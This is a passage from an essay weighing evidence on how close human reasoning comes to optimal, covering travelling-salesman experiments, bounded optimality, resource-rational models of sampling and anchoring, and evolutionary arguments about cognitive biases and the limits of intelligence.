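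The gap between perception and deliberate judgment is more puzzling. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* notes that people make near-optimal use of base rates when they interpret an ambiguous image, yet neglect them when they guess someone's occupation from a description. Researchers have blamed the poor judgments on too little experience with such problems, low stakes in the laboratory, the way the numbers are presented, distorted impressions of probability, and reluctance to think hard. Whichever explanation is right, the brain can evidently use base rates well in some circumstances. That makes it less likely that people neglect them because of a limit on what neurons can compute, though the visual system may have machinery that deliberate thought can't use.

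### The travelling salesman problem

Perception might be a special case, since animals have depended on it for hundreds of millions of years. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. People can attempt it without training, and mathematicians know how to find the best answer. With n points there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, which is 12 for 5 points, 181,440 for 10 and about 44 billion for 15.

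In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues gave 40 people maps of 10 to 120 points and asked them to join the points in the shortest tour they could. Participants drew the links with a mouse, could undo any of them and had no time limit. On the smallest maps, their tours were only a few percent longer than the shortest. The excess grew with the size of the map but levelled off at about 11 percent on maps of more than 70 points. The researchers estimated the shortest tours with a search program that may have missed slightly shorter ones, so the true excess could be a little larger. Results also vary between sets of maps. In other experiments, people's tours of one set of 20-point maps were about 8 percent longer than the shortest.

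Participants took about 1.7 seconds per point, including drawing time, whatever the size of the map. A map of 120 points took about three and a half minutes and has more than 10^196 possible tours, so participants can have compared only a tiny fraction of them. The time that common algorithms need to find good tours grows much faster with map size, and Dry and colleagues concluded that people use some simpler procedure.

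People can do better with more time. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people try the same maps as often as they liked and told them the length of each tour. The participants made 6,441 attempts in total and practised for 2.6 hours on average, and their last tours of a map were significantly shorter than their first. They tended to keep the links that belonged to the shortest possible tour and replace the others, although nobody had told them which were which. One participant found the shortest tour of a map in 16 attempts, while a standard search program took 1,600 steps in the best of 1,000 runs. But participants chose their changes less well as the attempts continued, and Acuña and Parada suggest that people ran out of ideas.

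*Wisdom of the Crowds in Traveling Salesman Problems* describes a method that combines different people's tours into one, using only the links they chose and not the positions of the points. Averaged over all the maps, the combined tours were better than the best individual's. The information needed for a better tour was therefore spread across a group of ordinary people.

Measured by tour length, one person's first attempt leaves little room for improvement. If someone's tour is 11 percent longer than necessary, a perfect planner would shorten it by about a tenth, from 111 km to 100. The reduction is smaller on rounds with fewer stops. *Vaximap*, an article about software that plans routes for vaccinating people at home, used Dry and colleagues' results to estimate how much further health workers would travel if they planned by eye. Most of the routes had 25 stops or fewer, and for these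 the estimated excess was under 5 percent.

Computers can find short tours much faster than people can. Dry and colleagues list an algorithm that draws a loop around the outermost points, adds the others where they lengthen the tour least, and then improves the tour by swapping segments. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the cube of the number of points, which is about 1.7 million for 120 points. At a billion steps a second, a computer would finish in about two thousandths of a second, roughly 100,000 times as fast as a person. Even if each step required a hundred operations, the computer would be about 1,000 times as fast.

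Computer programs can also solve much larger problems than people can. They have found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. People have only been tested on far smaller maps, but if a person could keep working at 1.7 seconds per point, drawing one tour of that map would take about 41 hours, and the tour would probably be more than 10% longer than the shortest one. A person could not prove that any tour of a map that size was the shortest.

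A person can therefore be within 11 percent of the limit and still be thousands of times slower than a machine. Which figure is the better measure of headroom depends on the task. A delivery driver with 20 stops cares about the length of the tour, while a chip designer with tens of thousands of connections cares about whether anyone can handle the problem at all.

People's ability to find good tours may also depend on seeing the points laid out. Someone given the same problem as a table of distances would have no outline to follow and no clusters to notice, and would presumably do much worse. Many planning and scheduling problems are equally hard and cannot be drawn as a map, so the 11 percent figure probably doesn't apply to them.

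### Charging for the cost of thinking

The calculations so far have ignored the time a real mind spends thinking, during which the world keeps changing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that accounts for this time. They began with perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what it has observed. No real agent can be perfectly rational outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. AI researchers had often settled for programs that find the right action eventually, but a chess program of that kind might take 10^50 times too long to move.

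Russell and Subramanian suggested judging the program and not the individual action. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, in its environment, as any other program that the same machine could run. In symbols, the best program is

l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments it may face, and V is the payoff it can expect there. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Most of them can't play chess, but under tournament rules at least one has the best expected results. That program will make mistakes that a faster computer would avoid, and it is still bounded-optimal, because nothing else that fits on the machine does better.

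For tasks where each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount, they proved that the machine should run the single method with the highest quality minus time cost. A more accurate method can therefore lose if it takes too long. The same can happen when a deadline may arrive at any moment. In one of their examples, a machine that sorts letters has to finish with each one before the next arrives. One method takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following 10 seconds, the slower method meets the deadline 30 percent of the time and earns 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on average. The faster one meets it 50 percent of the time and earns 0.25. The machine therefore earns more with the faster method, although an observer who looked only at completed answers would judge that method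 inferior.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They define the best heuristic for a brain as the one that maximises

expected payoff of the result − expected cost of the computation

among all the heuristics that the brain can carry out. The cost is mainly an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths do not suppose that people solve this equation in their heads, since solving it would itself be expensive. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the work, so that a person facing a decision usually has a suitable rule ready.

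Simon's satisficing is one example. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they take it without looking at the other five. This is a mistake by the usual standard, because one of those five might pay more. But if there is a charge for examining each gamble, stopping at the first good one can be the best policy, and economists have proved that it is for certain problems.

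Because nobody knows exactly what environment they are in, Lieder and Griffiths also define a weaker standard, under which a heuristic only has to be the best choice given what experience and evolution have revealed about the world. Someone who uses a poor rule in an unfamiliar situation may meet this standard by making the best use of what they have. Although this is fair when judging a person, it is a poor way to estimate how much better a mind could do, because a mind with wider experience would know that the rule was poor.

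### How many mental samples to take

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how much thinking is worthwhile in a simple case, starting from an odd feature of human predictions. In an experiment by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, people estimated quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The group's median answer closely matched the best prediction from the true distribution of baking times. But individual guesses varied, and their spread matched the range of likely baking times. Each person seemed to have thought of one or a few plausible cakes and answered accordingly.

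Vul and colleagues call each imagined possibility a sample. More probable possibilities come to mind proportionally more often. A driver deciding between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic once and take whichever route is clear, or picture it several times and take the route that is clear more often. Picturing it several times gives a better answer but takes longer.

Suppose the evidence favours one of two answers with a probability of 0.7. Someone who thinks without limit will always choose that answer and be right 70 percent of the time. A person who takes one sample chooses the likelier answer 70 percent of the time and the other answer 30 percent of the time. They are right in

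0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58 percent of cases.

With three samples, the majority favours the more likely answer with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. The person is then right in 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 of cases, or about 61.4 percent. Two samples are no better than one, because the person has to guess when they disagree. Continuing the calculation gives the following figures.

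| Samples | Correct answers | Gain per extra sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 58.0% | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 61.4% | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 63.5% | 1.1 points |
| 11 | 66.9% | 0.6 points |
| 21 | 68.9% | 0.2 points |
| Unlimited | 70.0% | |

We can subtract a fixed penalty, in percentage points, from accuracy for each sample. Going from one sample to three adds 3.36 points but incurs two more penalties, so one sample is better whenever the penalty exceeds 1.68 points. With a 2-point penalty, one sample scores 58 − 2 = 56 and three score 61.4 − 6 = 55.4. Guessing would be better only if the penalty exceeded 8 points.

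Unlimited thinking would therefore gain at most 12 points over one sample here, and it never gains more than 12.5 points on a question with two possible answers. If the evidence favours one answer with probability p, the gain is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.75. The gain is small when the evidence is weak, because even unlimited thinking is right little more than half the time, and when the evidence is very strong, because one sample is almost always right. If all values of p from 0.5 to 1 are equally common, one sample is right two thirds of the time, three samples 70 percent of the time, and unlimited thinking 75 percent of the time.

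Vul and colleagues treated each sample as taking time that could go to more choices. If someone has 100 seconds, needs one second to act, and earns a dollar for each correct answer with no penalty for wrong ones, they can guess 100 times and earn about $50. Spending an extra second on one sample before each choice would leave time for only 50 choices, so even a perfect record would earn only $50. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, drawing one sample per choice is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. More flexible rules, such as stopping once one answer is far enough ahead, led to about the same number of samples.

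The theory predicts that people should think more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier studies of probability matching, which psychologists have long regarded as an error. If one lever pays on 70 percent of trials and another on 30 percent, people tend to pull the better lever about 70 percent of the time, although they would earn more by always pulling it. Someone who took one sample before each pull would behave the same way. The more money people stood to gain by always choosing the better lever, the closer they came to doing so. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61.

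The result supports the theory, but these experiments are also a difficult case for it. A person who makes the same choice hundreds of times can work out once which lever is better and then keep pulling it, which takes no more thought than sampling afresh each time, and probably less. The effort of thinking therefore explains poor choices less well when the same decision is repeated hundreds of times than when a person makes one quick decision.

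The 12.5-point figure also depends on two assumptions. The first is that there are only two answers. Vul and colleagues also studied choices among as many as 32, and there the best number of samples rose to as many as 75 when each sample took little time, so deciding quickly lost more. The second is that the samples come from the correct probabilities, so the calculation leaves out any loss from biased samples. For example, someone who pictures plane crashes because they have seen them on the news will overestimate the danger of flying, and more samples will only make them more certain.

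### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

The same reasoning can explain anchoring, which pulls people's estimates towards a number they have just considered. In 2018 Lieder and colleagues proposed that people start at this number, the anchor, and adjust in small steps towards what their knowledge supports. Each step takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so eventually another step isn't worth the time. A person who stops there will, on average, still be on the anchor's side of the best estimate.

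An invented example shows how the bias arises. Someone's anchor is 80 units from the best estimate their knowledge allows, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Each unit of error costs them a penny, and each adjustment costs them 5 pence.

| Steps taken | Remaining error | Cost of error plus steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0p |
| 3 | 41.0 | 56.0p |
| 6 | 21.0 | 51.0p |
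| 9 | 10.7 | 55.7p |
| 12 | 5.5 | 65.5p |

The best policy is to stop after six steps, which leaves an error of 21 units toward the anchor. A psychologist who averaged the answers of a thousand such people would find a large, consistent bias, even though none of them could have done better overall by adjusting further. If each step took half as much effort, they should take nine steps, and the error would fall to about 11 units.

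This account predicts that people with more to gain from accuracy will move further from the anchor and that people in a hurry will stay closer to it. The experiments in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* did not show the effect of hurrying. The very weak link between anchoring and SAT scores is also hard to reconcile with the account, since students who think more quickly should need less time for each step and so take more steps.

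A supporter of the theory could reply that able students also have better uses for their time, so they give up just as much by working through the steps. That might be true, but nobody measured what the students' time was worth, and if the theorist can choose that value afterwards, the same reply would work for any result.

### The objection that costs can be chosen to fit

Almost any behaviour is the best choice under some assumed penalty for thinking. If people use a method that earns 50 when another would earn 60, a theorist can suppose that the better method carries an extra penalty of 11 and declare the behaviour optimal. In the sampling example, an observer who sees people take one sample can conclude that each sample carries a penalty of more than 1.68 points. Without other evidence for that penalty, the observer has only assumed that people think efficiently.

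The theorist can also choose which methods to treat as available to the brain. Lieder and Griffiths give an example in which the mind's basic operations include counting and recalling memories but not applying Bayes' theorem. This is reasonable for a quick judgment, but students learn to apply Bayes' theorem, and doctors can learn to count cases in an imagined group of 1,000 women. Many ordinary judgments stop being optimal if the theorist includes methods that people could learn in an afternoon, while including only what people already do rules out any improvement.

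Lieder and Griffiths reply that their method has rules against this. The researcher has to state the problem, the available operations and the resources each one uses, derive the best way to solve the problem from these assumptions, and test the resulting predictions against what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher may revise the assumptions only to make them better fit what is known about the mind. The revision has to stop once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still perform much worse than the model. The researcher can then conclude that people are not making the best use of their resources.

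In some experiments, people perform worse than the best possible strategy would. They watch moving dots and decide whether more are going left or right, earning points for each correct answer. Researchers can calculate how much evidence people should collect before answering to earn the most points per second. People in these experiments collected too much evidence and answered too slowly, although many psychologists think that people decide too quickly. The calculation already accounted for the time spent on each decision, so limited time does not justify their performance.

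Even this finding depends on the design of the experiment. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, point out that most such experiments run so quickly that pausing loses a lot and the best policy is to hurry. When they slowed the task down until the best policy was quite cautious, their participants' average strategy no longer fitted the earlier pattern. People may have a fairly fixed level of caution, which looks excessive in fast experiments and suitable in slow ones. If so, whether they look optimal depends partly on the pace the researcher picked, whereas headroom depends on how well they do at the pace of ordinary life.

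In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Rahnev (2020) objects that they sometimes slide from assuming that people make the best use of their resources to claiming that people really do. Rahnev considers the assumption a useful starting point for seeing where it fails. In their response to Rahnev and other commentators, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe their approach as an advance in method that can also help show how people's thinking could be improved. They say in their original article that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

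That answer defends the method, but it means the theory cannot prove that human thinking has no design shortfall. If a model reproduces a bias when given suitable values for the time and effort of thinking, the bias could be efficient. To show that it is efficient, researchers would have to measure that time and effort separately, for instance by timing each mental step or finding out how much people will pay to avoid it, and then predict behaviour on a new task using the same values. The 25 studies of probability matching partly meet this standard, because the stakes came from the experiments and not from the theory, but the number of samples was inferred from the choices themselves.

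### From design shortfall to resource shortfall

Suppose the theorists are right that every human bias is the best a brain can do with its limited resources. In the example with evidence of 0.7, people would be right 58 percent of the time, and if the effort of drawing each sample is equivalent to losing 2 points of accuracy, no other method the brain can run would serve them better. Their design shortfall would be zero. But the best reasoner with the same evidence would be right 70 percent of the time, so the whole 12-point difference would be a resource shortfall.

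A machine that lost a thousandth as many points per sample as the person could take 21 samples, lose about 0.04 points in total, and be right 68.9 percent of the time. It would use the same method and evidence as the person, and its answers would be better only because it lost fewer points per sample.

This holds for bounded optimality in general. If a larger machine can run every program that a smaller one can, at least as quickly, its best program is at least as good, because it can run the smaller machine's best program. How much better it can be depends on the task. The larger machine gains nothing in noughts and crosses, and on a two-answer question it gains at most 12.5 percentage points over answering from a single sample. But it can find the shortest route through 85,900 points on a map, which nobody could do by hand.

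A bias that is efficient for a brain does not support Yudkowsky's view that the brain's methods could be much improved. Computation that used fewer resources would still be an advantage, and in some cases the theory predicts its size. In the anchoring example, a machine that used a thousandth of the resources per step would do best to take 37 steps. It would finish about 0.02 units from the best estimate instead of 21, with practically no anchoring bias. But if the best estimate that the evidence allows is usually 30 units from the truth, the machine's answers will still miss by about 30.

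## Evolutionary reasoning: how close to optimal an evolved mind should be

Nobody can list all the methods a human brain could run, so experiments alone are unlikely to show how close people come to the best of them. Some writers instead ask how good a mind natural selection should have produced. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution has already found many of the rules people need. Yudkowsky took the opposite view, writing that humans are very far short of optimal design.

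### Why selection should leave few cheap improvements

Suppose a small genetic change gave people better memories and had no drawbacks. Its carriers would tend to leave more children, and the change would spread until almost everyone had it. Selection has acted on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, so most improvements of this kind should already have spread. The improvements we still lack should either have a hidden drawback or be ones that selection could not produce.

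The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that gains in one mental function normally come at the expense of another. In io9's *Why our minds have probably evolved as far as they can go*, a news report on their work, Hills gives the example of a driver who concentrates too hard on a car in their blind spot and may miss another that veers into their lane. Coffee makes people more alert, but also more anxious and less precise with their hands. Ritalin helps people with attention disorders but can make people with normal attention perform worse, as we would expect if normal attention is already close to optimal.

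Trade-offs don't establish the news report's conclusion that human intelligence has gone about as far as small changes can take it. In an invented example, a driver divides 100 units of attention between the road ahead and the traffic around them, and their safety is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives the best possible score, 14.1, and moving 20 units to the road ahead lowers it to 13.8. But a driver with 200 units could score 20. The trade-off limits what people can do with a fixed amount of attention, but it doesn't show how well a mind with more attention could do.

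Brain capacity is limited partly for reasons unrelated to thinking. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on whether people could improve on their own biology, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out that the brain is 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads. For people who were often short of food and had no surgeons, a bigger brain could have done more harm than good. Neither food shortages nor the difficulty of birth limits a machine that runs on mains electricity.

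Selection is also slow when an improvement is small. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. A mutation that raises fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) by 10 percent takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. One that raises it by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, and conditions may change several times in that period. We should therefore expect that selection removed errors that often killed people or left them childless, and that many errors that did little harm remain. The biases psychologists find today survived selection, so most of them probably made little difference to our ancestors' reproduction, though they may still do a lot of damage to a modern investor or patient.

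### When the two possible mistakes have unequal costs

Some biases may have survived because they were useful. In their error management theory, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss propose that when one kind of mistake is consistently worse than the other, selection favours minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 100 units of fitness, and if it flees from nothing, it loses 1. When the chance of a predator is p, staying loses 100p on average and fleeing loses 1 − p. Fleeing is better when

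100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose the animal hears 1,000 rustles that all sound alike, and predators cause 2 percent of them.

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 980 | 980 |
| Never flee | 20 | 2,000 |

An animal that flees from every rustle is wrong 98 percent of the time, but it loses less than half as much as one that never flees. A psychologist who scored it by its error rate would call it badly biased, yet no policy does better unless the animal can tell one rustle from another, which would take sharper hearing rather than better reasoning about the same sounds.

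*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) shows that the threshold for acting falls quickly as one mistake becomes more harmful than the other. If failing to act when action is needed does z times as much harm as acting needlessly, the best chooser acts once the probability that action is needed exceeds 1/(1 + z). That threshold is 50 percent when the two mistakes are equally harmful, 9 percent when z is 10 and 1 percent when z is 100. Most of the fall comes early, so even a moderate difference in harm can produce very lopsided behaviour.

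Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, consider an animal that sees a shape that could be a stick or a snake, where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If missing a snake is 50 times as bad as retreating from a stick, the animal should retreat even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Given the starting odds of nine to one, the chance that the shape is a snake is then about 2 percent. If snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the same model favours a bias towards ignoring them.

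The theory has also produced a new prediction. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, reasoned that for ancestral women, trusting a man who then left was a worse mistake than doubting one who would have stayed, so women should underestimate men's willingness to commit. They asked 217 students how far they agreed with statements such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. On a scale from 1 to 7, women averaged 4.52 and men 3.96. A second study, with 289 people, found the same pattern. The researchers predicted the difference in advance, which helps the theory, but they had no independent measure of how committed the men were. If the male students were flattering their own sex, the women may have been right.

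### Biased actions and biased beliefs

An animal that flees at a 2 percent chance of a predator could know the odds exactly and flee because staying is too dangerous. McKay and Efferson object that Haselton and Nettle count behaving as if something were true as believing it. When one error is more harmful than another, ordinary decision theory already implies that an animal should favor actions that avoid the worse one. The difference in harm justifies a distorted belief only if something prevents the brain from forming accurate ones, for example if the necessary circuits would use too much energy.

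Hearing is a good test of the distinction. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff in which people listened to loudspeakers that moved along cables. Listeners thought that approaching sounds, which grew louder, were moving faster and were closer than matched sounds that faded as they receded. Neuhoff's explanation is that preparing too early for an approaching object is safer than preparing too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to know the true arrival time and then decide how early to move. Someone who knows it can leave a wide margin for a falling rock and none for a ball they want to catch.

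A distorted belief of this kind is therefore a second-best solution, which helps only a mind that can't reach the best one. *The Evolution of Error*, a later paper by Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues, includes this condition when it says that biases can be adaptive given cognitive and evolutionary constraints. *Biases in Social Judgment* (Haselton and Buss, 2003) is right that a bias does not prove a flaw in the mind's design. But if a bias exists because accurate beliefs would need too many neurons, a mind with more neurons could have more accurate beliefs.

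Error management also doesn't explain many of the famous laboratory errors. A missed cancer is equally serious whether a doctor reads the screening figures as percentages or as counts of women, so differences in how serious the possible mistakes are can't explain why more people solve the problem when they get counts. It also isn't obvious which serious mistake someone avoids by judging that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

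### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the case for near-optimality into a question for anyone who proposes to improve the human mind: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They take this "evolutionary optimality challenge" seriously because evolution has produced brains far more complex than anything engineers can design. If nobody can answer the challenge for a proposed change, they advise us to suspect a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, each of which can be applied to a bias.

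One kind of answer is that the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post on LessWrong, applies this to availability, or judging by how easily examples come to mind. If someone on the African savannah 100,000 years ago heard that a lion had eaten a person, the victim was probably from their own band or a neighbouring one, which meant there were lions nearby. A modern American who hears about a shark attack may be hearing about the only one that year in a country of 300 million people. The rule is the same, but news organisations now choose the examples. People today can correct the error by looking up the statistics, which no hunter-gatherer could do.

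People may also want something different from what selection favoured. Sotala and the post both suggest that we evolved an inflated view of ourselves because it helps to win others over. If so, overconfidence may serve its evolutionary function extremely well and still be a fault for anyone who wants to know the truth. Selection favours accurate beliefs only as far as they lead to more offspring, so a mind that is close to optimal for reproduction could still be far from optimal for science.

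The remaining answer is that evolution could not have built the improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that no animal could grow a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip, however useful. The post's author could not see how this applied to methods of reasoning, and a reader suggested writing as an example. Evolution could not have given us skin we could write on and erase, and a finger that produced ink, so we had to invent notebooks. Written records help with hindsight bias, which is partly a failure to remember what we used to think, because forecasters can look up what they predicted.

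All three answers suggest that people have the most room for improvement in tasks that are recent or never affected how many children they had. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, and that writing is too new for the brain to have adapted to it fully. Experimental results fit this pattern fairly well, since people combine sight and touch almost perfectly but do badly with percentages. The pattern also limits the argument from bias, because if the worst errors occur in tasks that selection did not act on, they are poor evidence about how well the brain does everything else.

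### The mind as a patchwork

Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse although some large change would make it better. Selection works through small changes that each have to be at least tolerable, so it cannot pass through a bad design to reach a good one. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which our ancestors would probably have been better off without. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection could not shrink it away.

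The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Kluge* (2008) that much of the mind consists of kluges, clumsy solutions that work well enough. He thought evolution had produced them by adding new abilities to old machinery. Memory was one of his main examples. A computer can retrieve an item from a known location, but people recall things through cues and associations. Someone who wonders whether a colleague is lazy will therefore tend to remember the times when he was, which contributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what we already think.

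This is a reasonable explanation of the bias, and if it is correct, no small genetic change would give us a memory we could search systematically. But memory's clumsy evolutionary history doesn't prove that it performs poorly. Recall by association is quick, works from partial clues and often brings up what the situation calls for. Anyone who replaced it with an orderly index would have to show that the index kept these strengths. Old computer programs full of patches sometimes run better than their elegant replacements, because each patch fixed a real problem. Marcus gives us good reason to expect some design shortfall, but he doesn't tell us how large it is, and we can't work that out from how untidy the brain looks.

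### Why a mismatch is hard to prove

Mismatch, the idea that a rule suited our ancestors' surroundings but fails in ours, is the easiest of these explanations to propose and one of the hardest to test. The story about lions and sharks is plausible, but nobody has records of how reliable gossip was 100,000 years ago. If hunters exaggerated and travellers told stories about lions in distant valleys, the availability heuristic would have misled people on the savannah too, and we would need another explanation of why it survived.

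To establish a mismatch, a researcher would have to show that the availability rule worked well under ancestral conditions, that it works less well under modern ones, and that people inherit it rather than learn it from experience. The last condition matters because a child in any century could acquire the rule by learning from family stories that vivid examples signal nearby danger.

The laboratory may itself be an unfamiliar environment. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) argues that natural conditions vary from place to place and tend to persist, so good decision rules exploit these patterns. For example, an animal that has just found berries should usually look for more close by, because berries grow in clumps. The same rules can look irrational in experiments that remove these patterns.

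McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment that Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett published in 2009. Participants saw a sequence of finds and failures, such as fruit or no fruit, and predicted what would come next. They guessed as if finds came in streaks, although each outcome was in effect a coin toss, and they kept doing so throughout the task. The result fits the idea that people evolved to expect finds to come in clumps. But McKay and Efferson point out that no strategy beats any other at predicting a fair coin, so even a perfect reasoner had no reason to avoid guessing in streaks. The participants' guesses therefore did not prove that they believed in streaks. A better test would use sequences in which expecting streaks loses money, and would compare people who grew up in very different surroundings.

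Without tests like these, people can invent a story in which almost any bias was once useful, just as almost any behaviour is efficient under some assumption about how much time and effort thinking takes. Defenders of human reasoning can use such a story to argue that a rule was excellent where it evolved, and critics can use it to argue that the rule is bad where we live now. Both may be right, but the critics' point matters more for a machine that has to work in the modern world.

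### The stupidest possible species

In *Science AMA series*, a public online question-and-answer session, Bostrom (2014) drew a much bolder conclusion from evolution, saying that we are probably best thought of as the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". His reason, which does not depend on cognitive biases, is that we filled this role because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

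If intelligence rises slowly over many generations, and civilisation begins soon after some species becomes clever enough to start it, that species will be only just clever enough. Culture then changes far faster than genes do. People have been writing for about 5,500 years, or some 220 generations, and by Bostrom and Sandberg's figures even a mutation with a 10 percent advantage needs 92 generations to reach half the population. Evolution has therefore had too little time to make us much cleverer than the people who started civilisation.

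But the argument assumes that a lack of intelligence delayed civilisation. Modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. If they were already clever enough, and the delay came from an unstable climate or from populations too small to preserve inventions, our ancestors may have passed the minimum intelligence for civilisation long before it began, and kept getting smarter. A species also needs hands, speech and a habit of living in groups to build a civilisation. A slightly less intelligent animal with more of these advantages might have built one, so "stupidest possible" is probably too strong, although "not far above the minimum" may well be true.

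Even if Bostrom is entirely right, we still don't know how high intelligence can go. Suppose that civilisation requires an intelligence of 100 on some scale and that we score 101. Whether the highest possible score is 105 or 10,000, the first species to build a civilisation would score about 101. Similarly, the first vertebrates on land were presumably bad at walking, and nobody could have worked out from that how fast a cheetah would run.

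The argument does remove one reason for thinking that human intelligence is near the limit. We might suspect that little improvement was left if selection had optimized brains for science and engineering over millions of years, but it didn't. Bostrom relied mainly on the advantages of digital minds to argue that the limit is far away.

Other researchers have proposed reasons why the ceiling might be close. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that AI might one day meet a wall of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may face as well. He added that such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Whales are weak evidence for it, though, since much of a large animal's brain may serve its large body. If planning each extra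 step ahead doubles the work, a planner with 1,000 times our computing power could look only about ten steps further. Ten more steps would be decisive in chess but might be worthless in a political crisis that nobody can predict three steps ahead. Bengio said that nobody knew enough about the wall to offer more than informed guesses.

### Whether intelligence can be general

All of this assumes that minds can be more or less intelligent in general. If every mental skill is fitted to a particular environment, a mind far more intelligent than ours may be no more possible than an animal that is better adapted than others to every environment.

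In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, proposed that a program which makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. On his account, evolution made people intelligent by combining many specialised programs, which he calls idiot savants, for tasks such as judging distances, reading faces and avoiding infection. He argues that adding more programs widens the range of things a mind does well but never eliminates its areas of stupidity. The mind also has to decide which program to trust. When Tooby was halfway up a cliff, for example, his terror of falling interfered with his need to reach a safe place.

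The no-free-lunch theorem seems to support this view mathematically. Roughly, the theorem is that all learning methods do equally well when we average over every possible world. Suppose a learner sees three tosses of a coin and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four tosses, and any three opening tosses are followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. If we count all 16 equally, any rule for predicting the fourth toss is right in exactly 8 of them, so a rule based on patterns in the first three tosses does no better than always predicting heads.

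The usual reply is that we don't live in an average of all possible worlds. Suppose that only four of the sequences ever occur: HHHH, TTTT, HTHT and THTH. A learner that continues the pattern is then right every time, while one that always says heads is right half the time. The actual world also has a great deal of structure. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and the same physical laws hold in different places. A method that exploits these regularities can do better on a huge range of tasks, and it does worse only in worlds we will never encounter. Such methods also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight.

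The theorem therefore rules out a mind that is best in every conceivable world, but it allows one that is better than people at almost everything people care about. The difference between people and mice is an example on a smaller scale. A mouse has a better sense of smell and can live in smaller spaces, but a person can solve far more kinds of problem, so we would not usually say that human intelligence is only a different specialisation.

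Tooby's law is most convincing for a brain of fixed size, where tissue that serves one skill cannot serve another. A larger machine could keep programs for both skills and would lose only the effort of choosing between them. Tooby thought that evolution had explored only a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and that beyond it lay "a limitless wealth of new idiot savants", so he was not arguing that humans are near a limit. But he denied that general intelligence would simply appear as machines grew larger. That prediction looks weaker now that developers have trained single neural networks that write software, translate and solve mathematical problems, though he could reply that training creates many specialised programs inside one network.

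Conjecture, an AI company concerned about the risks of AI, reached a similar position. Its *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022) argues that each bias exploits some regularity in the world, and that evolution accumulated enough biases to produce general intelligence. Culture and then science continued the search for regularities in the same piecemeal way. Darwin, for example, worked out his theory from similarities between species, long before anyone understood the molecules involved. Yet the essay also holds that the result does not even approximate a perfect reasoner.

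These two claims are compatible, although people often treat them as rivals. A collection of shortcuts can work very well on the regularities it covers and miss all the others. If Conjecture is right, the important gap in human thinking may be the useful shortcuts that neither evolution nor culture has found, more than the biases psychologists have listed. The essay does not measure that gap, and the distance to a perfect reasoner would not measure it either, since no physical machine could be perfect. On this view, removing every known bias from a human mind would also remove much of what makes it intelligent, and something better would still be needed to replace it.

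## Field studies: human judgment against formulas and algorithms

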